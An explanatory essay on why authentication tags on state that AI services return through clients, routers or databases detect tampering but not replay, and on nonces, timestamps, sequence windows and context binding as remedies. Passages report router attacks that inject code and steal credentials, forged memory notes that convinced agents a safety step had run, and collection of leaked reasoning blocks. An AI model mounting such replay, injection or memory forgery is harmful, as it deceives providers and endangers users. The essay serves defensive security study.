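# Integrity without freshness: signed state and memory returned to AI agents through untrusted channels

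## Why does an AI system give its own state to someone else to carry?

State, in computing, is whatever a program must keep from one step to the next, such as the contents of a shopping basket, an account balance or the unfinished reasoning of a language model. A service can keep its state on its own machines, or it can send the state to a customer in a message and ask for it back with the next request, as many AI services now do. These services attach a short cryptographic check value, which reliably exposes any change made to the state while it was away. The check value does not show that the returned state is the latest version, that nobody has used it before, or that it belongs to the conversation in which it is returned.

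Web programmers had this problem years earlier. Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, by default keeps a visitor's session in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with every request. In *Replay attacks with cookie session*, a post to the framework's mailing list, James (2007) described a customer who restores an old cookie to get back money already spent. The official Rails security guide, *Securing Rails Applications*, now includes the same example, with the remark that storing credit this way is a bad idea to begin with.

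Suppose a shop grants customer 7 a credit of $100 and records the figure only in the cookie. The customer could open the cookie and type in a larger number. To detect such changes, the shop can use a message authentication code (MAC), which computes a short value, the *tag*, from the message and a *secret key*, a long random number that never leaves the shop's servers. When the cookie comes back, the server recomputes the tag from the text it received and compares it with the tag that came with the cookie. A customer without the key cannot produce the right tag for a new text. A *hash*, a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a text of any length, would not be enough, because the customer could edit the text and compute a matching fingerprint.

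| Cookie that the browser sends | Tag | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Grants the credit and sends cookie A: "customer 7, credit $100" |
| A | Valid | Sells an item for $80 and sends cookie B: "customer 7, credit $20" |
| B, edited to read "credit $900" | Invalid | Refuses the request |
| A, from a copy the customer kept | Valid | Sells another item for $80 and sends "credit $20" again |

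The customer now has $160 of goods for $100 of credit, and can paste cookie A back in as often as they like. Any unaltered cookie that the shop issued passes the check, including the one from before the first purchase.

Encryption does not prevent replay. Rails now also encrypts its cookies, using *authenticated encryption*, which hides a message and detects any change to it. An Internet draft by Rescorla describes how to build such a token. The server packs its state into a string S, encrypts S under one key to get EA, computes a MAC over EA under another key, and sends out both EA and the MAC. The customer can no longer read the balance, but can still send back a copy saved before the shopping.

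A tag differs from a *digital signature*, although programmers often call both "signatures". The author of a digital signature signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key, whereas only someone who holds the secret key can check a tag. "Signed" cookies in Rails are cookies with a tag, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls a field of encrypted data a "signature". Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes a cryptographer's series of tests on that field, which found no sign of an actual signature.

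The textbook remedy for the shop is a *nonce*, a value used only once. The server puts a new nonce in each cookie, keeps a list of those it has already seen, and refuses any cookie that repeats one. James noted that a site usually runs on several servers, so a customer can spend credit at one and present the old cookie at another, using a script to retry until the request reaches a server with no record of the purchase. A shared database of nonces would stop this, but the Ruby on Rails guide acknowledges that it would also defeat the purpose of keeping sessions in cookies. The guide recommends putting the credit in the database and only the user's identity in the cookie. Another participant in the 2007 thread pointed out that this still leaves a gap, because a cookie that amounts to "logged in as customer 7" stays valid after customer 7 has logged out of a library computer, and whoever recovers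 it can log in as that customer.

### Why services choose to store nothing

A *stateless* service keeps no record of a customer between requests. Mitchell's *A novel stateless authentication protocol* traces the idea to a 1997 paper by Aura and Nikander, who proposed sending the state along with the messages, protected by a MAC whose key only the server holds. They were concerned about denial of service. If a server keeps a record of each exchange, an attacker can fill its memory by opening thousands of exchanges and finishing none.

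For AI services, the everyday reasons matter more. If each request brings its own state, any server can answer it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which AI applications call outside tools, dropped its sessions in July 2026 for this reason. According to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), a request can now reach any copy of a tool server behind an ordinary load balancer, with no storage shared among the copies. *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?* (Madabhushi, 2026) describes the problems with the old arrangement. With two copies of a server and requests alternating between them, each later request had a one-in-two chance of reaching the copy that held its session. Operators had to pin each customer to one machine or run a shared store. Idle sessions also used up memory, and a restart could erase whatever a process held.

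Storage costs money too, and long reasoning takes up a lot of space. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) lists saving on storage as one of three purposes of encrypted reasoning. The other two are to hide the reasoning from competitors who would train their own models on it, and to stop users from editing it to steer the model.

Some customers also forbid the provider to keep anything. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. It explains that requiring customers to let the provider keep sensitive content would conflict with many organizations' security obligations. These customers still want the model to resume its reasoning where it stopped, especially after it pauses for a tool result. OpenAI's engineers found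 that passing earlier reasoning back to o3-era models improved results on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, by about 3%. To meet both demands, OpenAI encrypts the reasoning, sends it to the customer, decrypts it in memory when it returns, and writes none of it to disk, according to the company's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*.

### What goes out and comes back

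AI systems hand out four main kinds of state.

- A *reasoning block* is a model's hidden reasoning in encrypted form, which the client sends back on later requests; Anthropic's *Thinking* describes it as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, and Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes a close equivalent for the Gemini models.
- *Continuation state* is what a tool server needs in order to finish a call that it broke off, for instance to ask the user for a confirmation.
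- A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of an agent's state from which the agent can resume after a crash, a pause or a wait for human approval.
- A *memory record* is a note that an agent stores for later sessions and then acts on, and in the experiments of *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) forged notes persuaded agents that a safety step had already taken place.

Not all of these carry a tag in practice. Where they do, the tag protects them in the way it protects the shop's cookie.

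### Who carries it

A *relay* is any party that holds or carries state between its creation and its return. It can alter an item of state, withhold it, return it more than once, return several items out of order, or substitute one genuine item for another.

Usually the relay is the paying client. The client's program keeps the whole transcript and composes every request, so it can make any of these moves by editing a file. The client may have a motive, since a competitor who wants the hidden reasoning can buy access. Often it has none. Programs routinely shorten long conversations, rewrite earlier turns or change the list of tools midway, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives such changes as the most likely reason honest customers must adapt to its newer checks.

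Many clients reach the model through a third-party API router, a service that offers models from several providers at one address, often at a lower price. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how the router checks the customer's credential, picks a provider account from a pool, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, returns the answer and records the usage. The customer's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider, so the router's operator can read the prompt, the answer and the input and output of every tool. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that for coding agents this includes the contents of the customer's code repository.

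A router cannot read a reasoning block, because only the provider has the key, but it can drop one. Poixe, a router operator, tells its customers that it deletes all encrypted reasoning from their requests. Successive requests may go out under different provider accounts, and if the reasoning were left in, the provider would reject the second request because the organization does not match. Poixe warns that without the reasoning, agents may lose track of what they were doing or keep changing their plans.

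Other routers tamper with the traffic they carry or misuse the credentials in it. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) tested 28 paid routers, bought on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted storefronts, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code into the traffic. Two of the routers used triggers to evade detection. Seventeen touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one drained cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key the researchers had let it see. An honest operator can also end up passing on an attacker's traffic. When the researchers set up weakly protected decoy routers, 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed through them. Of these, 401 were already running in an autonomous mode, in which an injected command is especially likely to run before anyone sees it.

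Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found less serious problems in a November 2026 survey, *What the Middleman Delivers*. They tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses. Four routers returned tool calls even though the request had turned tools off, but this did not recur when the team repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) than the official service counted for the same request. At one of those five, the account balance showed that the customer paid for the extra tokens.

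The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues chose services with an English interface, public prices and payment by card or PayPal, and sent them harmless single requests. They note that attacks that depend on tools, credentials or long sessions might not show up. About 2% of routers in the earlier sample injected code, and at that rate a sample of 20 has a two-in-three chance of containing no such router. Neither survey measured how often routers replay state. Liu and colleagues defined their attacks as injection and theft of secrets, and the single requests sent by Wu and colleagues had no earlier state to replay.

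The tag on a reasoning block lets the provider check state that is returned to it, but it doesn't protect against injected code. The visible answer and the tool calls travel from the provider to the client, and Liu and colleagues found that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity on that path. A tag wouldn't help there, because the client would need the provider's secret key to check it. A digital signature would work, since the client could verify it with a public key.

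Databases hold checkpoints and memory records, and anyone who can write to the database has the same powers over them as a client has over its own transcript. An administrator who restores last week's backup after a disk failure unintentionally gives the system old state in place of new.

Finally, state can pass through strangers, because developers publish the logs of their sessions with coding agents, encrypted blocks included. Panfilov and colleagues collected 315,320 reasoning blocks from public repositories. Anyone who copies such a log holds genuine state that a provider made for somebody else, and anyone who resumes work from it trusts the publisher not to have swapped the blocks. Anthropic now restricts the blocks of some of its newest models to the account that created them or accounts linked to it, partly because transcripts leak.

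### Tampering and replay

The only thing a relay can do that a tag reliably exposes is *tampering*, which means altering the message before returning it. In a *replay*, the relay presents a genuine, unaltered message again, or in a context it was not made for. The customer with the old cookie carries out a *rollback*, a replay that puts an older version in place of the current one. *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* reports tests of both tampering and replay on reasoning blocks, in which the providers' servers rejected every altered block but accepted old ones without an error.

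A server that stores only its key cannot recognise a replayed message, because it has only the key and the message to check, and neither has changed since the first time. In *Stateless Protocols with Replay Attack Prevention*, Ransom (2015) told a programmer who wanted a stateless protocol that prevents replay that a stateless device must give the same response to the same input every time. Ransom added that replay should do no harm to a system that is entirely stateless. For example, a service that only converts miles to kilometres can safely answer the same request twice. Replay becomes a problem when a stateless check protects something that changes, such as the shop's stock or a bank account from which an agent can pay. To catch the repeat, the server would have to store something about the messages it has already accepted. Mitchell considers the direct way of doing this, which is to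 number every exchange and keep a log of those still open, and observes that it makes the protocol stateful again.

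## What does a valid authentication tag prove?

Cryptographers define the security of a MAC with a game between an attacker and a system that holds the key. Bellare and Rogaway describe this game in *Message Authentication*, a chapter of lecture notes.

1. The system draws a secret key K at random.
2. The attacker sends any message it likes and receives the correct tag. It can do this many times, choosing each message after seeing the earlier tags.
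3. The attacker can also submit pairs of a message and a tag, and learns whether each pair is valid.
4. The attacker wins if it submits a valid pair whose message it had not already had tagged in step 2.

A MAC is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a tiny chance of winning. An attacker can always guess, and q guesses at a τ-bit tag succeed with probability at most about q/2^τ. For a trillion guesses at a 128-bit tag, that is about 3 chances in 10^27. Bellare and Rogaway prove that for a MAC made from a *pseudorandom function* (a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key), an attacker can do better than guessing only by telling the function's outputs from random ones.

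Real attackers can influence what gets tagged. Customer 7 can get cookies for many different balances by buying things, and an AI provider's client writes the prompts that lead to the reasoning. Step 2 gives the attacker even more control, since no shop tags whatever a stranger types, so a MAC that is secure in this game is also secure against both of them.

### Why a replay is not a forgery

Replaying the shop's cookie A doesn't win the game. Suppose an attacker asks for a tag on "customer 7, credit $100", receives T, and then submits the same message with T. The system recomputes the tag, gets T again and answers "valid", but this doesn't count as a win because the attacker already had a tag for that message. The system would accept the same pair every time, even if nobody could ever forge a tag.

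A verifier must accept a replayed message that carries its original valid tag. Trevisan (2009), in *Notes for Lecture 7*, requires every message authentication scheme to satisfy Verify(K, M, Tag(K, M)) = True for every key K and every message M, so the same message and tag still verify under the same key when they are presented again.

Bellare and Rogaway acknowledge that in practice a replay should usually count as a forgery. Their example is an order to transfer $1,000 to party A, who keeps resending it to the bank. They leave replay out to keep the definition simple and to let a designer build the MAC first, then a receiver with memory. Trevisan also notes that the definition rules out every active attack except replay, which he leaves to "a higher level", so protection against replay depends on someone building that level.

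Meeting a stricter security definition does not prevent replay. Under *strong unforgeability*, the attacker also wins by finding a new tag for an old message, but a replay reuses the old message with its old tag. Bellare and Rogaway's definition for authenticated encryption does not cover replay either, because the attacker must produce a ciphertext that the system never issued, and a  saved reasoning block is a ciphertext the system has already issued.

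Longer tags only make guessing harder. NIST's *Block Cipher Modes*, the US government standard for a MAC called CMAC, calculates the minimum tag length in bits by dividing the number of failed attempts the system will tolerate by the acceptable risk of a forgery, then taking the base-2 logarithm. If the system tolerates 1,024 failures and a risk of one in a million, 30 bits are enough. Someone who replays a cookie makes no failed attempts and doesn't need the key, so neither a longer tag nor a longer key stops them.

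Digital signatures have the same gap. In *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* (1994), Syverson describes a customer, Ann, who signs a bank transfer with a key that only she knows. An eavesdropper, Eve, copies the signed request and sends it again later, and the bank's machine finds Ann's genuine signature on it. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand, 2026) reviews 53 recent studies that verify protocols by computer. It defines unforgeability with a formula: if a signature on message m is valid under A's key, then A signed m at some time. If Ann signed the transfer once, the formula holds however many times the bank pays. The review lists a separate property, non-equivocation, which under one definition guarantees that nobody can get a single message accepted twice.

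### What the tag leaves open

A valid tag shows that someone with the key computed it for exactly this message at some time. As NIST points out, the party who presents the message may not be the one who made it. If the server needs to know anything more, the information must be in the message, under the tag, and the server must check it. Otherwise several things remain open:

- Age: the shop may have issued the cookie a minute ago or a year ago.
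- Prior use: the customer may already have spent the credit.
- Order: if each of an agent's notes has its own tag, a relay can return them in a different order.
- Completeness: a relay can leave out a note, and the tags on all the others are still valid.
- Intended recipient: two services that share a key will accept each other's messages.
- Place in a conversation: a tagged "yes, go ahead" is just as valid after a different question.
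- Truth: if an attacker tricks an agent into saving a false note, the agent's software will put a valid tag on it.

Trevisan shows how to protect the order and completeness of a long message split into blocks, each with its own tag. A conversation whose turns are tagged separately has the same structure. If each tag covers only its own block, an attacker can rearrange, repeat or remove blocks. If the tag also covers the block's number, the attacker cannot rearrange blocks but can still cut off the end of the message, or combine the first block of one message with the second block of another. Adding a random identifier shared by all the blocks of a message prevents such combinations, but the attacker can still cut off the end. The scheme is secure only when each tag also covers the total number of blocks.

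This last step isn't possible while a conversation is still going on, because nobody knows its final length when the service tags the first turn. A transcript that a relay has cut off after turn 5 is identical to the transcript as it stood at turn 5.

### Where a replayed message comes from and where it goes

Syverson also counts reusing part of a message as a replay. He sorts replays by the *run* (a single execution of a protocol) in which the message originated. For state that a client carries, a run corresponds roughly to a session.

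A replayed message can come from earlier in the same session, as when a client returns the reasoning from turn 2 in place of the reasoning from turn 9. It can also come from another session. If the two sessions overlap, Syverson calls the attack an *interleaving*. For example, a user with two chats open might move an approval from one to the other. If the attack doesn't require the sessions to overlap, it is a *classic replay*, as when a client returns last month's cookie. Syverson's example is an attack that Denning and Sacco found on a well-known protocol for distributing keys. The attacker records an exchange, takes as long as necessary to break its session key, and then replays one message from it. The victim accepts the old, broken key as a new one and believes that the other party is present.

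Syverson also sorts replays by destination. The message may reach the intended recipient late (a *straight replay*), go back to its sender (a *reflection*) or go to a third party. With carried state, the service that made the message is also the intended recipient, so ordinary replays are straight ones. A replay to a third party happens when, for example, a client takes a record made by a shop's refund service to the shop's payment service, and both services use the same key.

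Three origins and three destinations give nine classes of replay, which Syverson uses to show how little each common defence covers. Checking that a message is recent helps only against classic replays, because all the messages in an interleaving may be recent. Tying a message to its run stops replays from other runs but not replays within the same run. Including the sender's name stops reflections, and adding the recipient's name also stops diversion to third parties, but neither name stops a straight replay.

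### From agreement to one-to-one agreement

Lowe (1997), in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification*, distinguished four levels of what one party, A, can conclude after an exchange that was apparently with B. *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (2018), which applies the levels to mobile phone networks, summarises them in plain words:

| Level | What A can conclude |
|---|---|
| Aliveness | B has taken part in the protocol at some time, perhaps with someone else |
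| Weak agreement | B has taken part with A, perhaps with different data |
| Non-injective agreement | B has taken part with A, and both have the same data |
| Injective agreement | In addition, each run by A matches a separate run by B |

Only the fourth level excludes replay. Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*, write the levels as formulas about two kinds of event. With "issue" and "accept" in place of their terms, and n for the data, the third level becomes:

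For every Accept(n) at time i, there is an Issue(n) at some time j.

The fourth level adds a condition:

There is no other Accept(n) at any time different from i.

Say the shop issues cookie A at 9:00 and accepts it at 9:05 and again at 9:20. Non-injective agreement holds because, both times, the shop accepted a cookie it had issued. Injective agreement fails because it requires a separate issuance for each acceptance, and the shop issued the cookie only once.

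An unforgeable tag ensures that every accepted message was issued, but not that each was accepted only once. Computer-checked proofs in *Strands Rocq* (2025) treat these two requirements separately. For one group of simple protocols, the proof of non-injective agreement relies on the attacker's inability to forge the shared key, while the proofs of injectivity and injective agreement also need a fresh nonce.

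If the shop grants customer 7 a $100 credit in March and another in June, and the two cookies are identical, a server that enforces the formula for injective agreement will refuse the second one. Each issued message therefore needs something unique in it.

Wilson and colleagues distinguish agreement on the data from agreement on the other party's identity. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the site usually does not know who the visitor is, though both sides hold the same data. They call this *one-way* agreement and define non-injective and injective forms of it. They observe that an earlier formal analysis of TLS 1.3, the protocol behind such connections, had proved only the non-injective form. That proof did not exclude replay attacks on TLS, though it did not show that they were possible either. Similarly, a tag on the words "credit $100" alone shows only that the shop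 issued the credit to somebody. Adding the customer's number shows which customer the shop issued it to, but not how many times that customer has used it.

Even injective agreement does not guarantee that the state is the latest version. If the shop cancels the $100 credit before customer 7 has spent any of it and sends a new cookie with a balance of zero, the customer can still present the old cookie for the first time. The shop issued that cookie once and accepts it once, so injective agreement holds, but the customer spends credit that the shop has cancelled.

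### "Once said" and "believes"

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, approached the problem through what a recipient is entitled to believe. Their system, usually called BAN logic, distinguishes between "Q once said X" and "Q believes X". Three of its rules lead from a received message to a conclusion about the world:

1. If P believes that only P and Q share the key K, and P receives X encrypted under K, then P may believe that Q once said X.
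2. If P also believes that X is *fresh*, meaning that nobody sent it in any message before the current run, then P may believe that Q believes X now.
3. If P also believes that Q is an authority on X, then P may believe X.

Burrows and colleagues assume that encryption under K shows where a message came from, so a valid tag supports only the first rule's conclusion, that the sender once said the message. The second rule is the only one in the logic that turns "once said" into "believes". When the shop receives cookie A after the first purchase, it may conclude that it once said "customer 7 has $100", which was true when the shop said it.

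If a message contains a fresh number, the entire message is fresh. When two parties are both online, P can send Q a new random number and Q can return it in an encrypted reply, which Q must have composed after receiving the number. A cookie can't contain a number that the server generates when the cookie comes back, because the server computed the tag earlier and the client has no key to compute another. If each request counts as a new run, carried state is never fresh in the strict sense of the logic, since the service always sent it in an earlier run. The shop needs to know whether the old statement still holds.

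The third rule concerns truth. BAN logic assumes that senders believe what they say and does not address untrustworthy participants. It therefore cannot handle an agent that has recorded an attacker's lie as its own memory. Syverson adds that BAN logic's notion of freshness covers only classic replays, because it does not reject a message from another run that began after the current one.

### Putting the context under the tag

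*Context binding* means including the user, session, request or position in the data the tag covers, so that the state fails verification in any other context. With a plain MAC, the server can add these details to the message before computing the tag. Bellare and Rogaway describe a sender who forwards messages from many parties. The sender puts the originating party's number in front of each message before computing the tag, so that party 1 cannot pass off a message as coming from party 2.

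Authenticated encryption has a separate input for this purpose, called *associated data*. The tag covers this data, but the cipher does not encrypt it, and it need not be sent with the message if the server can reconstruct it later. CCM, a common form of authenticated encryption, takes a key, a nonce, a message and associated data. The IETF, which publishes Internet standards, requires that the sender never reuse a nonce under the same key, because reuse would destroy the security of the encryption. The nonce does not prevent replay, because decryption does not check whether it has been used before.

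In the following example, customer 7 is talking to the shop's support agent in session 12. A manager approves a refund, and the server sends the customer's program a record that reads "refund of $40 approved". The program returns the record when the customer is ready to receive the money. The table shows what happens with three versions of the tag.

| What comes back | Tag covers only the record | Tag covers record and customer | Tag covers record, customer and session |
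|---|---|---|---|
| The record with $40 changed to $400 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| A copy sent by customer 8 | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| A copy sent by customer 7 in session 13 | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| A second copy sent by customer 7 in session 12 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| The record sent in session 12 after the manager has withdrawn approval | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

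The refusals in the second and third rows depend on where the server gets the context. It must take the customer's number from the login on the current request and recompute the tag with that number. If it reads the number from the returned message, customer 8 can leave "customer 7" in place and the tag will be valid. The server must also assign session numbers itself, or customer 7 could open a new session and call it 12.

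The fields need clear boundaries as well. A server that joins the numbers without a separator turns both "customer 1, session 23" and "customer 12, session 3" into 123, and computes the same tag for both. Syverson describes an attack of this kind on a key-exchange protocol. Eve sends Bob two random numbers joined together where he expects one. Bob encrypts them along with a name. Eve later sends the result back to him as a message, and he uses the first number, which Eve knows, as the session key.

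Context binding also restricts honest users, who may have good reasons to move state. For example, a router may send successive requests through different provider accounts. Deciding how much of the context to bind is harder for reasoning blocks, because ordinary programs often edit the conversation around them.

More detail about the customer or session would not change the last two rows of the table, because the customer, session and record are the same each time. The server needs to track what it has already accepted to refuse the second copy. It can refuse the withdrawn approval only if it knows what has happened since it issued the record, or at least set a time limit that has expired.

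## How can a verifier tell a new message from an old one?

A verifier that uses only a fixed key and the message itself cannot tell a new message from an old one, because the key and the message are both unchanged when the message is sent again. Making the decision partly random doesn't help. A server that rejected a random tenth of all requests would reject a tenth of the honest ones, and a customer whose old cookie was rejected could send it again.

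The verifier needs another input, one that changes between the first time it receives a message and the second. This can be a clock or stored state that the verifier updates whenever it accepts a message. The client can't supply this input, because it can repeat whatever it sent before. In a 1998 discussion of HTTP, one participant observed that a server gets no replay protection if it keeps no state and accepts whatever nonce the client quotes back. Lawrence answered that a server can construct nonces that nobody can reuse, and that the server doesn't have to store anything for each nonce. He also pointed out that some HTTP devices have no clock. Without a clock, the server would still have to store something that changes, such as a counter.

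*Freshness* covers three separate guarantees. *Recency* means that the sender made the message within a stated period. *Single use* means that the verifier accepts the message at most once. *Latest version* means that no newer version of the same state exists. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* defines "temporal authentication" as message authentication plus uniqueness (single use) and timeliness (recency). The textbook chapter *Identification and Entity Authentication* names the same two guarantees. An online shop that accepts its own cookies back from a browser also needs the latest-version guarantee.

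### Timestamps with an expiry

The shop can write the time of issue into the cookie and have the tag cover it. When the cookie comes back, the server checks the tag and refuses the cookie if it is older than a set limit, say 10 minutes. This takes no memory and provides recency, but not single use. If the shop issues cookie A at 9:00 and customer 7 spends the credit at 9:02, the customer can still send the old copy as many times as they like until 9:10.

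A short limit annoys slow shoppers, so the shop may decide to renew the timestamp on every visit, but this creates a larger vulnerability. Customer 7 can keep a copy of cookie A in a second browser and load a page there every nine minutes. Each time, the server sends back "credit $100" with a new time of issue, so the old balance never expires.

The method also depends on the clock. If someone sets the server's clock back by an hour, every cookie that expired during the last hour becomes valid again. When one machine writes the timestamp and another reads it, the two clocks must roughly agree. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, avoided timestamps wherever they could because a network of independent computers may have no reliable common source of time. A service that checks its own timestamps needs only its own machines' clocks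 to agree.

### An old key in a new conversation

Needham and Schroeder wanted two parties, A and B, to obtain a shared key from an authentication server that already shares a separate secret key with each of them. Their protocol has five messages:

1. A sends the server both names and a nonce.
2. The server replies under A's key with the nonce, B's name, a new session key CK, and a sealed packet for B. The packet contains CK and A's name, encrypted under B's key.
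3. A forwards the packet to B.
4. B sends A a second nonce, encrypted under CK.
5. A subtracts one from B's nonce and returns the result, encrypted under CK.

A can tell that the second message is new because it contains the nonce A has just chosen. B has no such evidence about the packet. Needham and Schroeder noted that B would have to remember A's old keys indefinitely to be sure that CK is new, so they added the last two messages to remove that need.

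Those two messages are enough as long as nobody else ever learns CK. In Denning and Sacco's attack, an enemy records an old packet and later obtains the key inside it. The enemy sends B the old packet, receives B's nonce, decrypts it with the stolen key, subtracts one and answers correctly. B's challenge and the answer are both new, but they show only that the other party knows CK now, not when the server issued it. *Authentication Revisited* summarised the criticism as being that the enemy could impersonate A indefinitely.

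In the repair from Denning and Sacco's *Timestamps in key distribution protocols* (1981), the server puts the time T into B's packet so that B can refuse an old one. The timestamp also replaces the closing exchange of nonces, which reduces the number of messages from five to three.

B can now tell that a message is recent, but can no longer tell whether it is a repeat. The Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key* (2002) records an attack that Lowe published in 1997. The enemy copies A's packet on its way to B and sends it again at once. T is still recent, so B concludes that A wants a second session and accepts the same key for it. The enemy doesn't need to know the key. If A's first session contained an encrypted payment order, the enemy can replay that order too, because it decrypts correctly in the second session.

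A protocol can also show that a message is new without using clocks. Suppose B gives A a random number before A contacts the server, and the server puts that number into B's packet. B then knows that the server made the packet after B chose the number. *A key distribution protocol using event markers* also found Needham and Schroeder's protocol open to playback, and it presents a replacement that doesn't require the parties to keep absolute time.

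### A list of used identifiers

For electronic mail, Needham and Schroeder accepted timestamps after all, since the sender may be offline when the mail arrives and cannot answer a challenge. In their scheme, the recipient keeps a register of the sender and timestamp of each item it accepts. It chooses a period T, long enough to cover both clock differences and delivery time, and refuses an item if its timestamp is more than T old or if its sender and timestamp are already in the register. The recipient can delete entries older than T, because the time limit alone is enough to refuse those items.

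The same method works for tokens. The server puts a random identifier and a time of issue in each token, under the tag, and remembers the identifiers it has accepted until the tokens expire. Suppose it accepts 1,000 tokens a second, each valid for 600 seconds, with identifiers of 16 bytes:

1,000 × 600 × 16 bytes = 9,600,000 bytes, or 9.6 MB

That is the most space the identifiers can take up, excluding the overhead of the table that stores them. Without an expiry, the server could never delete any of them, and a year at the same rate would add about 505 GB.

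If the server is short of memory, it can store the identifiers in a *Bloom filter*, a compact table that always matches a stored identifier but sometimes gives a false match for a new one. With a false-match rate of 1%, 600,000 identifiers fit in about 0.7 MB. At full load, the shop would then refuse one honest customer in a hundred, which is tolerable only if the consequence is mild, such as having to log in again.

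A list of used identifiers can fail in several ways even on one machine. If two copies of a token arrive together and the server looks up both before recording either, it accepts both, so looking up and recording must be one indivisible step. If the server takes the identifier from a part of the request that the tag doesn't cover, the customer can change it and pass off an old token as new. A restart may empty the list while the tokens are still valid. And if the server accepts a payment but its reply gets lost, it will refuse an honest customer who tries again. The server can avoid this by storing its reply with the identifier and resending it instead of repeating the payment.

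The server can avoid some of these problems by keeping a list of unused tokens and deleting each one when a customer returns it. If this list is erased, the server rejects every outstanding token, whereas erasing a list of used tokens makes it accept old ones. However, the server must keep an entry for every token that customers never return.

Most services run on many machines. Suppose the shop has 20 servers, and cookie A, with its credit of $100, is valid for ten minutes.

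| What the servers remember | Most copies of cookie A they accept in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Nothing; they only check the expiry | As many as the customer can send |
| Each server keeps its own list | 20 |
| All servers use one shared list | 1 |
| Each cookie names one server under the tag; only that server accepts it and keeps a list | 1 |

With separate lists, customer 7 could buy 20 items at $80 each, or $1,600 of goods. If the load balancer picks servers at random, a retrying script like the one James described reaches all 20 servers after an average of about 72 requests. Each restart that empties a list allows one more purchase.

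A shared list adds a network trip to each request. When the servers can't reach it, they have to turn customers away or risk accepting replays. Naming one server in the cookie removes the need for a shared list, but it ties the customer to that machine, which stateless services are designed to avoid.

### Sequence numbers and the sliding window

If one sender numbers its messages in order, the receiver can remember far less. IPsec, a family of protocols that protects individual packets between two computers or networks, uses this method. *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005) has the sender number its packets from 1, adding one each time, and the tag covers the number. Packets can arrive out of order on the Internet, and a receiver that required strict order would reject good ones. The receiver therefore keeps the highest number accepted so far and a *sliding window*, a row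 of bits that marks which of the most recent numbers it has already seen. Every receiver must support a window of at least 32 packets, and the default is 64.

Suppose a receiver with a window of 64 has accepted packet 1,000 but hasn't yet seen packets 936, 940 or 950.

| Packet that arrives | Decision | Window afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | Accept | 937 to 1,000 |
| 950 again | Refuse: already seen | 937 to 1,000 |
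| 936 | Refuse: below the window | 937 to 1,000 |
| 1,010 with an invalid tag | Refuse | 937 to 1,000 |
| 1,010 with a valid tag | Accept | 947 to 1,010 |
| 940 | Refuse: below the window | 947 to 1,010 |

The receiver never accepts the same packet twice, but it loses a few genuine packets that arrive very late. It needs 8 bytes for the row of bits and at most 8 for the highest number. The receiver may look up the number before checking the tag, so that it can discard duplicates without checking their tags, but it must not move the window until it has verified the tag. Otherwise anyone could send a forged packet with an enormous number, and the receiver would reject all the genuine packets after it.

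A replay window ensures that the receiver accepts each packet at most once, but not that the packet is recent. An attacker can hold back a packet and everything after it, then deliver them hours later, and the receiver will accept them as new if the two sides are still using the same key.

The numbers must also never restart under the same key. With 32-bit numbers, a sender must agree on a new key before it sends its 2^32nd packet, about 72 minutes in at a million packets a second. The optional 64-bit numbers would last more than half a million years at that rate. When administrators enter keys by hand, a computer that loses its counter in a reboot would restart at 1 with the old key. The standard therefore advises against offering replay protection with such keys, and requires a sender that uses it anyway to preserve its counter through reboots.

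Kent also says that replay protection is unavailable when several senders share one stream, because the protocol cannot coordinate their counters. An AI service has the same problem when many servers issue state under a common key. Either the servers must share a counter for each customer, or each server must number its messages separately and the verifier must track every series.

### Challenge and response

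The verifier can also create a new value and ask for it back. In the Open University's free online course *Network security*, Alice wants to be sure that Bob's message is not a replay. She picks a random number, encrypts it and sends it to him. Bob decrypts the number and binds it to his message, and Alice checks for it when the message arrives.

A recording from an earlier day doesn't contain the new number, so Alice gets recency without having to agree with Bob on the time. If she also accepts only the first reply to each number, she gets single use.

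Sending a challenge adds a trip across the network. The numbers must be unpredictable, or an attacker could ask Bob today for the answer to tomorrow's challenge. Alice also has to remember each number until its reply arrives. If she saves memory by sending each number out with a tag and then accepting any number that carries her tag, an attacker can replay the number, the tag and Bob's reply together, which is also the flaw in the server that accepts whatever nonce the client quotes back.

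TLS uses this method for ordinary web traffic. At the start of each connection, the server contributes a random value, from which both sides derive their keys. Data that an attacker recorded from an earlier connection fails verification under the new keys.

### When the client sends before the server answers

The extra trip slows down every page, so TLS 1.3 lets a returning browser skip it. During one visit, the server gives the browser a *ticket* that stands for a shared key. On the next visit, the browser can send its first request, called *early data*, along with the ticket. The server hasn't yet contributed a random value, so an attacker can copy the opening message with its early data and send both again.

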